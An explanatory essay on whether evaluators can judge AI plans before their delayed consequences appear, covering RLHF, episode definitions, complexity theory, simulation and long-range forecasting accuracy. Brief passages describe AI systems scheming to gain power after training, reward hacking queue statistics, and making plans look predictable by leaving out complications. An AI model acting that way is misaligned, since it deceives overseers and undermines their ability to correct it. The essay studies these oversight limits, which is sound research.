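# Judging actions whose consequences unfold after the feedback is given

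## Feedback, outcomes and the time between them

Developers shape modern AI systems partly by judging what the systems do. A person or another AI system scores an answer, a plan or a piece of software, and training then makes similar behaviour more or less likely. Many of the consequences appear only after the score is given. For example, advice that reads well may lead to a bad purchase a month later, and software that passes every test may turn out a year later to be nearly impossible to change. Anyone who scores such work before the consequences appear has to rely on what they expect to happen.

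The delay matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because a common argument for optimism in that field is that judging is easier than doing. A diner can tell a good meal from a bad one without knowing how to cook, and if the same holds for plans and software, people can supervise systems more skilled than themselves. But the diner judges the meal after eating it, and it is much less clear whether the argument holds when people have to judge an action before seeing its consequences.

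The *generator* is the person or system that proposes or carries out an action, and the *evaluator* is the person or system whose judgment becomes the feedback. The *evaluation advantage* is how much easier it is to judge a proposal well than to produce a good one. The *horizon* is the time between an action and the consequence that matters, and a *delayed outcome* is a consequence that appears only after the evaluator has given feedback.

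### How a judgment becomes training

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score called the *reward*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat. It reads the room's temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. An algorithm then adjusts the switching rule so that choices that brought reward become more common, and after many rounds the heater comes on when the room is cold.

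In the textbook version, training looks for the rule that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on up to step T − 1. Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and T the number of steps in the *episode*, the stretch of activity whose results can affect the reward. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away carries less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Anything that happens after the episode ends adds nothing to the sum.

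A thermostat can rely on a thermometer, but no instrument measures whether a paragraph of advice is helpful, so developers of language models turned to people's opinions. Their method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022. By Lambert's account, the developers first trained a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and good replies. People then compared alternative answers to the same prompt, and the developers used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about an 88% chance that a person prefers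 the higher-scoring answer. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model applies a modest amount of human judgment to a much larger amount of training. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that InstructGPT used about 50,000 human comparisons for about 300,000 training episodes. If the people comparing answers tend to overlook some kind of consequence, the reward model learns to overlook it too, and repeats the mistake throughout training.

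RLHF also shortens the episode to one prompt and one answer, usually without discounting because no later rewards exist to discount. What the user does with the answer falls outside the episode and can influence the reward only through the evaluator's expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) centres its criticism of RLHF on this point. Feedback given before the outcome is called *foresight feedback*, while *hindsight feedback* comes from an evaluator who has seen the outcome, real or simulated.

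By 2026, RLHF was one of several training stages. Much of the newer training uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of opinions. These checks have the same timing problem as opinions do, because they can only assess what exists when they run.

### Why judging looks easier than doing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the intuition an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. Someone training a system to play Go needs to know who won but not which moves won the game, because the learning algorithm traces the victory back to particular moves. People could therefore train systems on tasks they could not perform themselves, and use those systems to help evaluate still harder work, so that supervision would keep pace with capability.

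Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, offers a formal parallel. Known methods for finding a round trip that visits every city on a road map exactly once can take exponentially long in the worst case, but checking a proposed trip takes only one pass down the list. Most computer scientists believe this gap between finding and checking is real for a large class of problems, although nobody has proved it.

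Leike's 2022 essay adds everyday cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones without knowing how to build one. The essay's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, and separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. That is only about 15 percentage points more than if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers. Agreement between people who read the same pages in the same month is also weak evidence that either committee picked the work that mattered ten years later.

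Some optimists go further and hold that judgment *generalises* better than capability. They expect an AI system's grasp of what people value to hold up in new situations at least as reliably as its skills do, even as the system grows more capable. They point out that a reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what judging requires by training on human writing about right and wrong. Young children know what they want, and when they have not got it, years before they can get it for themselves. Checking a proof is in theory easier than finding one. An evaluator can also treat anything it is unsure about as bad, whereas a generator has to act despite uncertainty and get the details right.

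Experiments support part of this. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained evaluators on easier reasoning problems and found that they remained effective on harder ones, where they could help improve a generator. But the result concerns difficulty, not delay. An evaluator with enough skill can tell whether a chain of reasoning is sound as soon as it is written, without waiting for later events.

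In nearly all the evidence, the evaluator already has the relevant facts and needs only to apply a standard to them. The round trip is on the page, the football score is on the board, and the disappointed child already has the wrong toy. Judging a plan also requires predicting the situation it will lead to. Someone may know which of two hospitals they would rather be treated in but have no idea which of two management plans would produce it. Good values are no substitute for that prediction, and neither is caution. An evaluator who rejected every plan with uncertain long-term effects would reject almost every important plan, and leaving things as they are has uncertain long-term effects too.

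Proponents of the argument acknowledge this limit. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the reasons unaided people cannot evaluate some tasks, and give the example of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. In his 2022 essay, Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback, as when a reviewer must approve a program before anyone may run it. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily solutions can be verified, and one of his five conditions is that verification takes seconds. His counterexample is a diet of bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test on a population.

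### What counts as an episode

Whether an outcome is "delayed" depends on where the episode ends, which is less obvious than it seems. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has the most careful treatment of this question. The report examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power afterwards. Such systems would have goals that extend past the end of the episode, so Carlsmith had to define where an episode ends.

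In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of that report, Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode* from the *incentivized episode*. The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural to the developers, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which consequences can affect the training updates. If training runs from January to July, no update can respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be far shorter.

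The incentivized episode can be shorter or longer than the intuitive episode. Suppose that an AI system reorganises a hospital's appointments and a manager is supposed to rate the result after a week, so the intuitive episode is one week. If the manager instead fills in the form on Monday after reading the plan, the incentivized episode is a few hours long. If the system keeps running the hospital and starts each week with the previous week's backlog, the incentivized episode may be longer than a week.

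Carlsmith illustrates the longer kind with a game in which an agent chooses each day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's agent. If training counts only the current day's reward, the agent should learn to take the single point, and simple learning algorithms did so in experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020). Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, although it nominally ignored later days. Q-learning chooses based on the average past reward for each option, and because generous days tended to follow generous days, giving the points away was associated with higher rewards. Calling a day or a week an episode therefore does not ensure that training ignores what happens afterwards.

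The incentivized episode is the one that matters for delayed outcomes, so "episode" means the incentivized episode from here on. It limits what can affect the updates, but not what a system may end up pursuing. In another of Carlsmith's examples, training that rewards gold coins collected over ten minutes could still produce a system that aims to maximise gold coins over all time, because that goal can earn the same reward as maximising coins within the ten minutes.

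### One appointment system, three kinds of outcome

In the simple version of the hospital example, the manager looks at the results on the seventh day and gives a rating, and nothing later affects the training.

Some outcomes occur within the week. The manager can see how long callers waited, how many slots stood empty and whether two patients turned up for the same slot. Reading these figures is much easier than designing a timetable for dozens of clinics, so the evaluation advantage is intact. A system might still improve the queue statistics by quietly closing one of the phone lines. This would be *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. But the evidence would already exist, and the manager could find it by looking harder.

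Other outcomes fall after the week but are *predictable*. Suppose the new timetable turns follow-up slots into first appointments. The waiting list shrinks at once, and the first week looks very good. The clinic now sees 120 new patients a week, 60% of them need a follow-up six weeks later, and the timetable has 40 follow-up slots a week. From the seventh week, 72 patients will need those 40 slots each week, and the backlog will grow by 32 a week. The manager's figures don't show this, but anyone who checks the timetable and does the multiplication can predict the backlog and mark the plan down on day seven, before it starts to build.

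Foresight feedback works here, and in principle it can work perfectly. Carlsmith notes that an evaluator who predicted consequences without error would produce the same updates as one who waited for them. (Carlsmith still counts such consequences as outside the episode, since the update responds to the prediction and not to the event.) But the evaluator must do some of the planner's work, and the more of it they do, the smaller the evaluation advantage. How much they must do is disputed. A manager with more time, or with an AI assistant to trace the knock-on effects, will still give a more accurate rating.

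The remaining outcomes are late and *hard to predict*. Suppose the timetable also sends each patient to whichever doctor is free. Over two years, people with chronic illnesses may stop coming because they no longer see a doctor they know, or they may be seen sooner and have their complications caught earlier. Receptionists who knew the regular patients may leave, and family doctors may start referring patients elsewhere. The net effect depends on how hundreds of people respond to the change and to one another, and the manager might study it for a month and still not know whether it will be good or bad.

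Only outcomes of this last kind remove the evaluation advantage outright. The manager still knows what a good hospital is and could choose between two futures if someone described them both, but cannot tell which future a plan will lead to, however carefully they read it. The manager will then rate plans by how good they look in the first week, and training will produce more plans that look good in the first week. A more capable generator does not help, since it may only get better at producing impressive first weeks. The problem is worse if the generator can foresee the exodus of patients and the manager cannot, because producing a plan is then easier than judging it.

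Predictability is a matter of degree, and training does not need an evaluator who is always right. An evaluator who picks the better of two plans 55% of the time still supplies a useful signal over thousands of decisions, provided the errors are random. That is a strong assumption. If evaluators reliably overrate plans with quick visible gains, more ratings will strengthen the bias instead of averaging it away.

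Much therefore depends on how many important actions have unpredictable effects, which is an empirical question. The answer varies with the tasks, the evaluators, what developers choose to train, and the time horizon, since forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they look. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that there was not yet much training on long-term goals in the real world, but that the field was clearly heading towards it, with tasks such as running a business for profit. Two months later Leike, by then also at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand what their models produced, and that research on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks" had made little progress in 2025.

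Researchers can at least measure the size of the unpredictable class. They can record how evaluators rank a set of proposals, wait for the results, and count how often the higher-ranked proposal turned out better.

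## Is foreseeing a plan's effects as hard as making the plan?

Some people expect that count to come out badly, and their argument needs no experiment. A plan is good or bad because of its effects, so anyone who judges it in advance has to predict them. But predicting effects is also most of what a good planner does. Someone who can judge a plan well could therefore nearly have made it, and the evaluation advantage would vanish for exactly those plans whose consequences arrive late.

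The first two steps are hard to fault. An evaluator can sometimes skip the prediction by trusting a planner with a good record, but somebody had to watch the earlier plans play out to establish that record. The third step is weaker, because a planner has to search as well as predict. A planner who must put each of 30 clinics in either the morning or the afternoon has about a billion timetables to choose from, while the evaluator has to think about only one. When a task involves no search, the evaluator saves no work. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking an answer takes about as long as working it out.

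So the evaluator escapes the search but not the prediction, and people disagree about how much that leaves.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, argues that people cannot inspect an AI's output and tell whether its effects will be good. He reasons that those effects depend on the real world, which people only partly understand, and that a much smarter system also considers options people never think of. If people could foresee everything the system's plan would do, he argues, the system would have to be weaker than they are in that field. He gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the full design of an air conditioner. They could not work out why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never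 heard of.

They could, however, switch it on and feel the cold air. Not understanding a machine matters much less when its effects are quick. But for decades many cooling machines also contained gases that slowly damage the ozone layer, which chemists worked out only in the 1970s. Users could not have felt this damage, and the engineers who designed the machines did not know about it either.

Yudkowsky's claim is also stronger than it needs to be, because an evaluator only has to foresee enough of a plan's effects to tell whether it is better than the alternatives.

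Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. That fairly describes most laboratories, but researchers usually verify things by trying them. An engineer tests a new chip by running programs on it. A chemist can confirm within days that a molecule binds to its target, but has no comparably quick way to learn whether it harms the liver after ten years of use. Experience in research therefore supports Christiano mainly where the test is quick, and is much weaker evidence about judging a ten-year plan on paper.

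Christiano concedes something similar in the same essay. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and running into failures they can't ignore. Christiano expects alignment to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because developers can build valuable products without solving it. Christiano also expects the first very powerful systems to learn from small tasks with short feedback loops and to combine those skills in large projects. An evaluator would then seldom have to judge a ten-year plan during training. This helps as long as combining good parts produces a good whole. In the hospital example, each clinic's timetable could look sensible while the overall system left chronic patients without a doctor they knew.

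John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took the opposite side in a 2024 essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Wentworth expects that serious research into almost any object in the house, such as the keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would turn up a flaw that makes life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth adds the example of a sore neck, which turns out to come from the position of the chair, desk and screen. Another example is a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, that fails if any part fails. When the product fails after launch, the worker who made one connector still can't tell whether the connector was to blame.

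A buyer could discover many of the refrigerator's flaws today by asking the right questions, so a better-informed evaluator would solve that problem. The sore neck, by contrast, is a delayed outcome, since the chair feels fine in the shop. The 100-part product is a harder case, because even with hindsight feedback, an evaluator can't tell which worker to reward.

Several commenters objected that Wentworth had attacked the claim that verification is *easy*, when Christiano's claim is that it is *easier than generation*. Someone who cannot choose the ideal refrigerator will still get a far better one by choosing than by building. Christiano did not join the discussion. One commenter said they had reviewed a colleague's code much faster than they could have written it, but found out whether the feature was worth building only after people had used it for a few months.

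The commenters are right about what Christiano claimed, but it isn't enough for training that evaluating a plan is easier than making one. An evaluator might spend a hundredth of the planner's effort but pick the better plan only 51% of the time, which would make its choices a very poor reward signal.

### What complexity theory says

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives a precise comparison of the difficulty of judging a plan and making one in an idealised setting. The world is described by a list of yes-or-no facts, and actions change those facts with known probabilities. The evaluator must decide whether a given plan reaches a goal with more than a required probability, while the planner must decide whether any plan of limited size does.

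Their example is building a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one, and a failed attempt at building destroys an existing moat half the time. Evaluating the plan "dig, dig, build" means calculating its chance of success. The chance of having a moat after two digs is 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4, or about 44%. Finding the best three-step plan means comparing all eight possible sequences. The best is to build three times, which succeeds about 58% of the time.

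Two facts give four possible states of the world, but 50 facts give more than a quadrillion, and exact calculation quickly becomes hopeless. Computer scientists sort such problems into classes by how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. These are the classes for the main cases:

| World and plan | Judging a given plan | Finding a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| No chance involved; a fixed list of actions | P | NP |
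| Chance involved; every possible state written out | PL | NP |
| Chance involved; world described by facts; a plan without loops | PP | NP^PP |
| Chance involved; world described by facts; a plan that can loop | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Each problem is *complete* for its class, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, and PL is a class of especially easy problems within P. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a round trip through every city. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible runs of a random process succeed. NP^PP adds a search, in which the computer guesses a plan and then answers a PP question about it. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

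The third row is closest to real planning, since nobody can write out every state a hospital might be in. In that case, judging a single plan exactly is at least as hard as *finding* the round trip, because PP contains NP. Plans with uncertain effects therefore don't fit the familiar pattern in which finding an answer is hard and checking it is quick. Finding a good plan is probably harder still, although nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

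In the last row, where plans can loop, judging a plan is as hard as finding one by this formal measure. A plan that can loop is more like a standing policy, such as "whenever the queue passes 50, open another clinic", and many of the plans whose late effects matter most are standing policies.

### Estimating instead of calculating

All these results concern exact answers in the worst case. The evaluator's problem is so hard partly because it includes distinguishing a plan that succeeds exactly half the time from one that succeeds slightly more often, which a hospital manager doesn't need to do. Littman and colleagues also point out that simulating a single step is easy. The computer goes through the facts one by one and flips a weighted coin for each. An evaluator with such a simulator can run the plan from start to finish many times and average the results.

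Suppose each run gets a score from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent runs misses the plan's true average by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). For this bound to guarantee an error under 0.05 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible states or the horizon, so a ten-year plan needs the same 738 runs as a one-week plan, although each run takes longer.

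Planners have no equally general shortcut. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) shows how to choose good actions using only a simulator, with an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm tries every action several times, then does the same from each state it reaches. With two actions and five tries of each, the work grows tenfold with every step, so looking ten steps ahead takes about ten billion simulated steps, compared with 7,380 to estimate the value of one given ten-step plan.

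Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) note in *Graph Sparse Sampling* that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case if the planner has no information about how the simulator works. Their method reuses the same simulated futures to compare many candidate actions. Under extra conditions, including enough overlap between the states that different actions lead to, the computation it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. The advantage of evaluation then shrinks because planning takes less computation, which is no reason to trust the evaluator less.

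Sampling often misses rare disasters. If a plan has a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. In 738 runs, the chance is about 7%. The average score wouldn't reveal the risk either, since a catastrophe that rare lowers it by at most 0.0001. An evaluator can do better by starting simulations from situations that look dangerous, but must first know which situations those are.

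### Where an accurate model would come from

It is often feasible to run thirty thousand simulations, but much harder to get the accurate simulator that the calculation depends on. If the hospital's simulator is built on the assumption that people with chronic illnesses will keep coming whichever doctor they see, a million runs will show that the new timetable works, with a very small margin of error, even if many of those patients would actually stop coming.

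The length of the plan also matters here because errors in the model can build up over many steps, although sampling error does not grow with length. If each simulated step has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one wrong step. In chaotic systems, a tiny error can eventually ruin the forecast.

A better model might come from the generator itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. It also shows how to extract those predictions by repeatedly offering the agent two mutually exclusive goals and recording which one it pursues. Each choice shows which goal the agent acts as if it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices together determine the underlying probabilities. In a small test environment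 with 20 states and 5 actions, the extracted model was accurate on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

This is good evidence for the third step of the original argument, that planning well requires prediction. It also suggests that an evaluator may be able to access what a capable generator knows. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its world completely, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to worlds that the agent sees only in part. The original theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which is a bigger problem for safety because it rules out permanent damage.

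The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If an agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent on goals with up to 500 parts, the theorem guarantees that the extracted probability of an event with a 50% chance is within about 3 percentage points of the truth. For an event with a 1-in-10,000 chance, the permitted error is nearly seven times the probability, so the agent could treat a disaster that rare as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model.

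Side effects create an even bigger gap between what the generator and the evaluator must understand. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models in Pieces* that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever is irrelevant to their goals. A generator rewarded for a short waiting list in the first week must understand the waiting list, but it may know nothing about why chronic patients stay or leave. An evaluator who cares about those patients has to understand both. Judging the plan then takes more foresight than making it, and extracting the generator's model would not help because that model lacks the knowledge about chronic patients.

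### Veto, reasons and predictable plans

If the evaluator does get the generator's model, or is another copy of the same AI system, the two share their blind spots. If both believe that patients don't mind which doctor they see, the evaluator's approval is no evidence that the belief is true. The engineers who designed the early air conditioners could have reviewed one another's work for years without foreseeing the damage to the ozone layer.

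An evaluator that shares the generator's model can still be useful. It can catch mistakes in how the generator used the model, such as failing to work out the follow-up backlog. It can also apply a different standard. A generator looks for the plan with the best expected result, but an evaluator can veto a plan whose possible results vary too widely, even when the average looks good.

An evaluator can also ask for reasons. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike said that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but can judge much more easily whether something is a bug once another AI system has pointed it out. The same goes for a predictable late effect. A manager who overlooked the backlog can confirm it in a minute when a critic shows them the 72 patients and the 40 slots. If the critic instead warns that chronic patients will drift away over two years,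 the manager knows what to worry about but still has no quick way to check.

For effects of that kind, the best response may be to ask for a different plan. No general method can decide, for every possible computer program, whether it will stop running. Yet a beginner can write a program that obviously stops, and a reviewer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Similarly, the manager can send back the timetable that assigns patients to whichever doctor is free, and ask for one that shortens the queue while keeping each patient with the same doctor. They don't need to predict what every possible timetable would do.

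When plans are predictable, an evaluator also overrates its top choice less. Suppose a generator submits 100 plans that are all worth 0.5, and the evaluator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 0.75, only because the evaluator overrated it most. If the plans are predictable enough to cut the standard deviation to 0.02, that figure falls to about 0.55. Picking the most attractive of many proposals favours those the evaluator understands least, and a preference for predictable plans counteracts this. Training that rewards only steps an overseer approves can build in the same preference.

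An evaluator that strictly applies this preference will reject some of the best plans along with the dangerous ones because, as Yudkowsky argues, some of the best plans work for reasons the evaluator cannot follow. How much this matters depends on the task. A hospital can probably shorten its queues using only ideas its managers understand, but the restriction may put a company at a serious disadvantage against less cautious rivals. The generator may also learn to make plans *look* predictable by leaving out complications or describing them with unwarranted confidence. An evaluator can guard against that only by comparing earlier predictions with what happened, which it cannot do for a two-year plan until two years have passed.

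## How forecasting accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens

A few researchers have tested forecasts over much longer periods than two years. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists how likely certain events were over the next 25 years, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could compare the answers with what had happened. Records like this are rare, and most cover world events rather than the effects of a particular plan. But an evaluator who has no idea what will happen in the world will also struggle to predict how a plan would change it.

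### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who answers 50% always scores 0.25.

A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. If one in ten of the events in a set happens, a person who answers 0% to everything scores 0.10 without knowing anything about the events. The same answers would get only 0.5, the score for guessing, on the *area under the curve* (AUC). AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

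Suppose a forecaster gives 70% and 40% to two events that happen, and 50% and 10% to two that don't. The average Brier score is (0.09 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4, or about 0.18. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one event that happened and one that didn't, in which the event that happened got the higher probability. Here it is 0.75, because three of the four pairs are in the right order and only the 40% and 50% forecasts are reversed. AUC is closer to what training needs, because an evaluator mostly has to rank plans correctly.

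### Up to a year ahead

The Good Judgment Project, a tournament that Tetlock helped to run for a US intelligence research agency, asked large numbers of volunteers about world events, mostly one to six months ahead. The organisers called the most accurate participants *superforecasters*. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the project's AUC by horizon in his 2019 review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

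Just before a question closed, nearly all forecasters favored the correct outcome. About 375 days before closing, ordinary participants did about as well as chance, while superforecasters still did much better than chance and about as well as they had at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy beyond one year, but the tournament had no questions that ran long enough to test that.

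### Five to twenty-five years ahead

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the 25-year results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers compared their forecasts with a rule that gives every case a probability equal to the rate at which change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

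| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Forecasters still showed some foresight beyond five years. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had about half the error of the simple rule. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the others. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists. Both groups had about a third less error than the simple rule at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

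The sample is very small, though. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every nuclear change in it. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, which an evaluator of AI plans can't do. They attribute whatever skill they found to easy questions in a calm period.

A good record is also weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, against 18% for the others. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but an attack would have reversed the ranking, and there is only one outcome to judge by.

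### Why the long-range record is so thin

We rely on 47 forecasters because Muehlhauser searched for more evidence and found very little, even though people have made long-range predictions for centuries. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Others are precise but concern figures that no agency kept collecting. Forecasters seldom attached probabilities, so nobody can tell a confident mistake from a hedged one, and there is usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. Nobody seems to have checked the forecasts from the most prominent exercises, which probably gave forecasters less reason to be careful.

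Tetlock wrote that expert accuracy in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out", a claim that is often repeated. Muehlhauser re-examined it and found that accuracy did decline, but that the difference between short-term and long-term accuracy was smaller than he had expected from the claim.

Forecasting websites have far more data, but at shorter horizons. In a 2021 analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dillon collected 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, where hobbyists record predictions. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so the distant forecasts were more accurate. On Metaculus, a similar site with stricter rules, scores got slightly worse with distance, rising from 0.151 to 0.169.

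Forecasts can seem more accurate at longer horizons, probably because people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose forecasters are scored on two questions, with lower scores being better. On whether a stable country will still exist, they score 0.02 ten years ahead and 0.01 one year ahead. On who will win a close election, they score 0.24 a year ahead and 0.15 a month ahead. Accuracy falls with distance on each question, but when the four scores are combined it seems to rise, because the score drops from 0.15 at a month to an average of 0.125 at a year and 0.02 at ten years.

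The pseudonymous researcher niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, separated these effects by comparing early and late forecasts on the same question. The later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites. But the data could not show how far ahead forecasts become worthless. The estimates across all forecasts ranged from about a day to 18 years, depending on the site and the type of curve. The Good Judgment Project's figures may have a similar problem, because only questions that stayed open for more than a year have forecasts made 375 days out.

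Dillon also found that, on both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap was wider at longer horizons. A correction fitted to the PredictionBook data lowers a 70% forecast made more than five years ahead to about 49%. Dillon warns against trusting the exact figures, but the direction is plausible. People who have just read a detailed account of how something could happen, such as a plan, tend to forget how rarely such things happen.

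### Forecasting the effects of programmes

Bernard, also at Rethink Priorities, studied forecasts of the effects of interventions, which is much closer to an evaluator's job. He used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with results up to 20 years later. A statistical model predicted each late effect from earlier measurements. For example, it could predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data (an eight-year forecast) or from six years of data (a four-year forecast). Comparing forecasts of the same effect prevents the result from being distorted by some effects being harder to predict than others.

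The squared error grew by only 0.0009 a year, with effects measured in standard deviations of each outcome. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the error may not have grown at all. Someone who starts with no opinion about a programme should give its forecast a weight of v / (v + n), where v is the variance of the true effects, which was 0.054, and n is the variance of the forecast's error. At that rate of growth, n would be 0.018 after 20 years, and the weight would still be 75%.

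This is the most encouraging evidence in the field, but it comes from favourable conditions. The model learned from records of other people whose late outcomes researchers already knew, and no such records exist for a new kind of plan. Researchers may also be more likely to follow up programmes whose effects they expect to last. Bernard also corrected the forecasts for an average bias, which he could measure only because he had the real results.

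Twenty years of data also can't show how fast the error grows after that. If it keeps growing at the same rate, a forecast's weight falls to 10% after 561 years. The same fall takes 68 years if the growth speeds up moderately and 13,276 years if it slows down.

### Chaos and its limits

The rate of decline is better understood in some systems, including *chaotic* ones, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error starts at size E₀ and doubles every d days, its size after t days is E₀ × 2^(t/d). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit L, which happens after d × log₂(L/E₀) days.

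Better measurement extends forecasts surprisingly little. If errors double every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, because the smaller error needs about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to grow as large as the original one. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

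The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied this to AI in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argued that if much of the world behaves like this, extra intelligence adds less and less foresight as the horizon grows, so an AI system that plans years ahead would have little advantage over people who use AI tools for shorter tasks.

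Nobody can foresee the third year in detail, so a generator can't exploit knowledge of it that the evaluator lacks. But the plan can still make that year better or worse, and neither of them can predict which. A planner can also gain a large, lasting advantage without a three-year forecast if it measures the situation again every week and does slightly better than its rivals each time.

Many long-run effects are not chaotic. niplav gives the example of a double pendulum. Its swings are hard to predict a second ahead, but after an hour it will certainly be hanging straight down, because friction will have stopped it. Tetlock and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether politics behaves this way. Sceptics think small accidents send history off course permanently, while moderates think many systems correct themselves and stay predictable for long periods.

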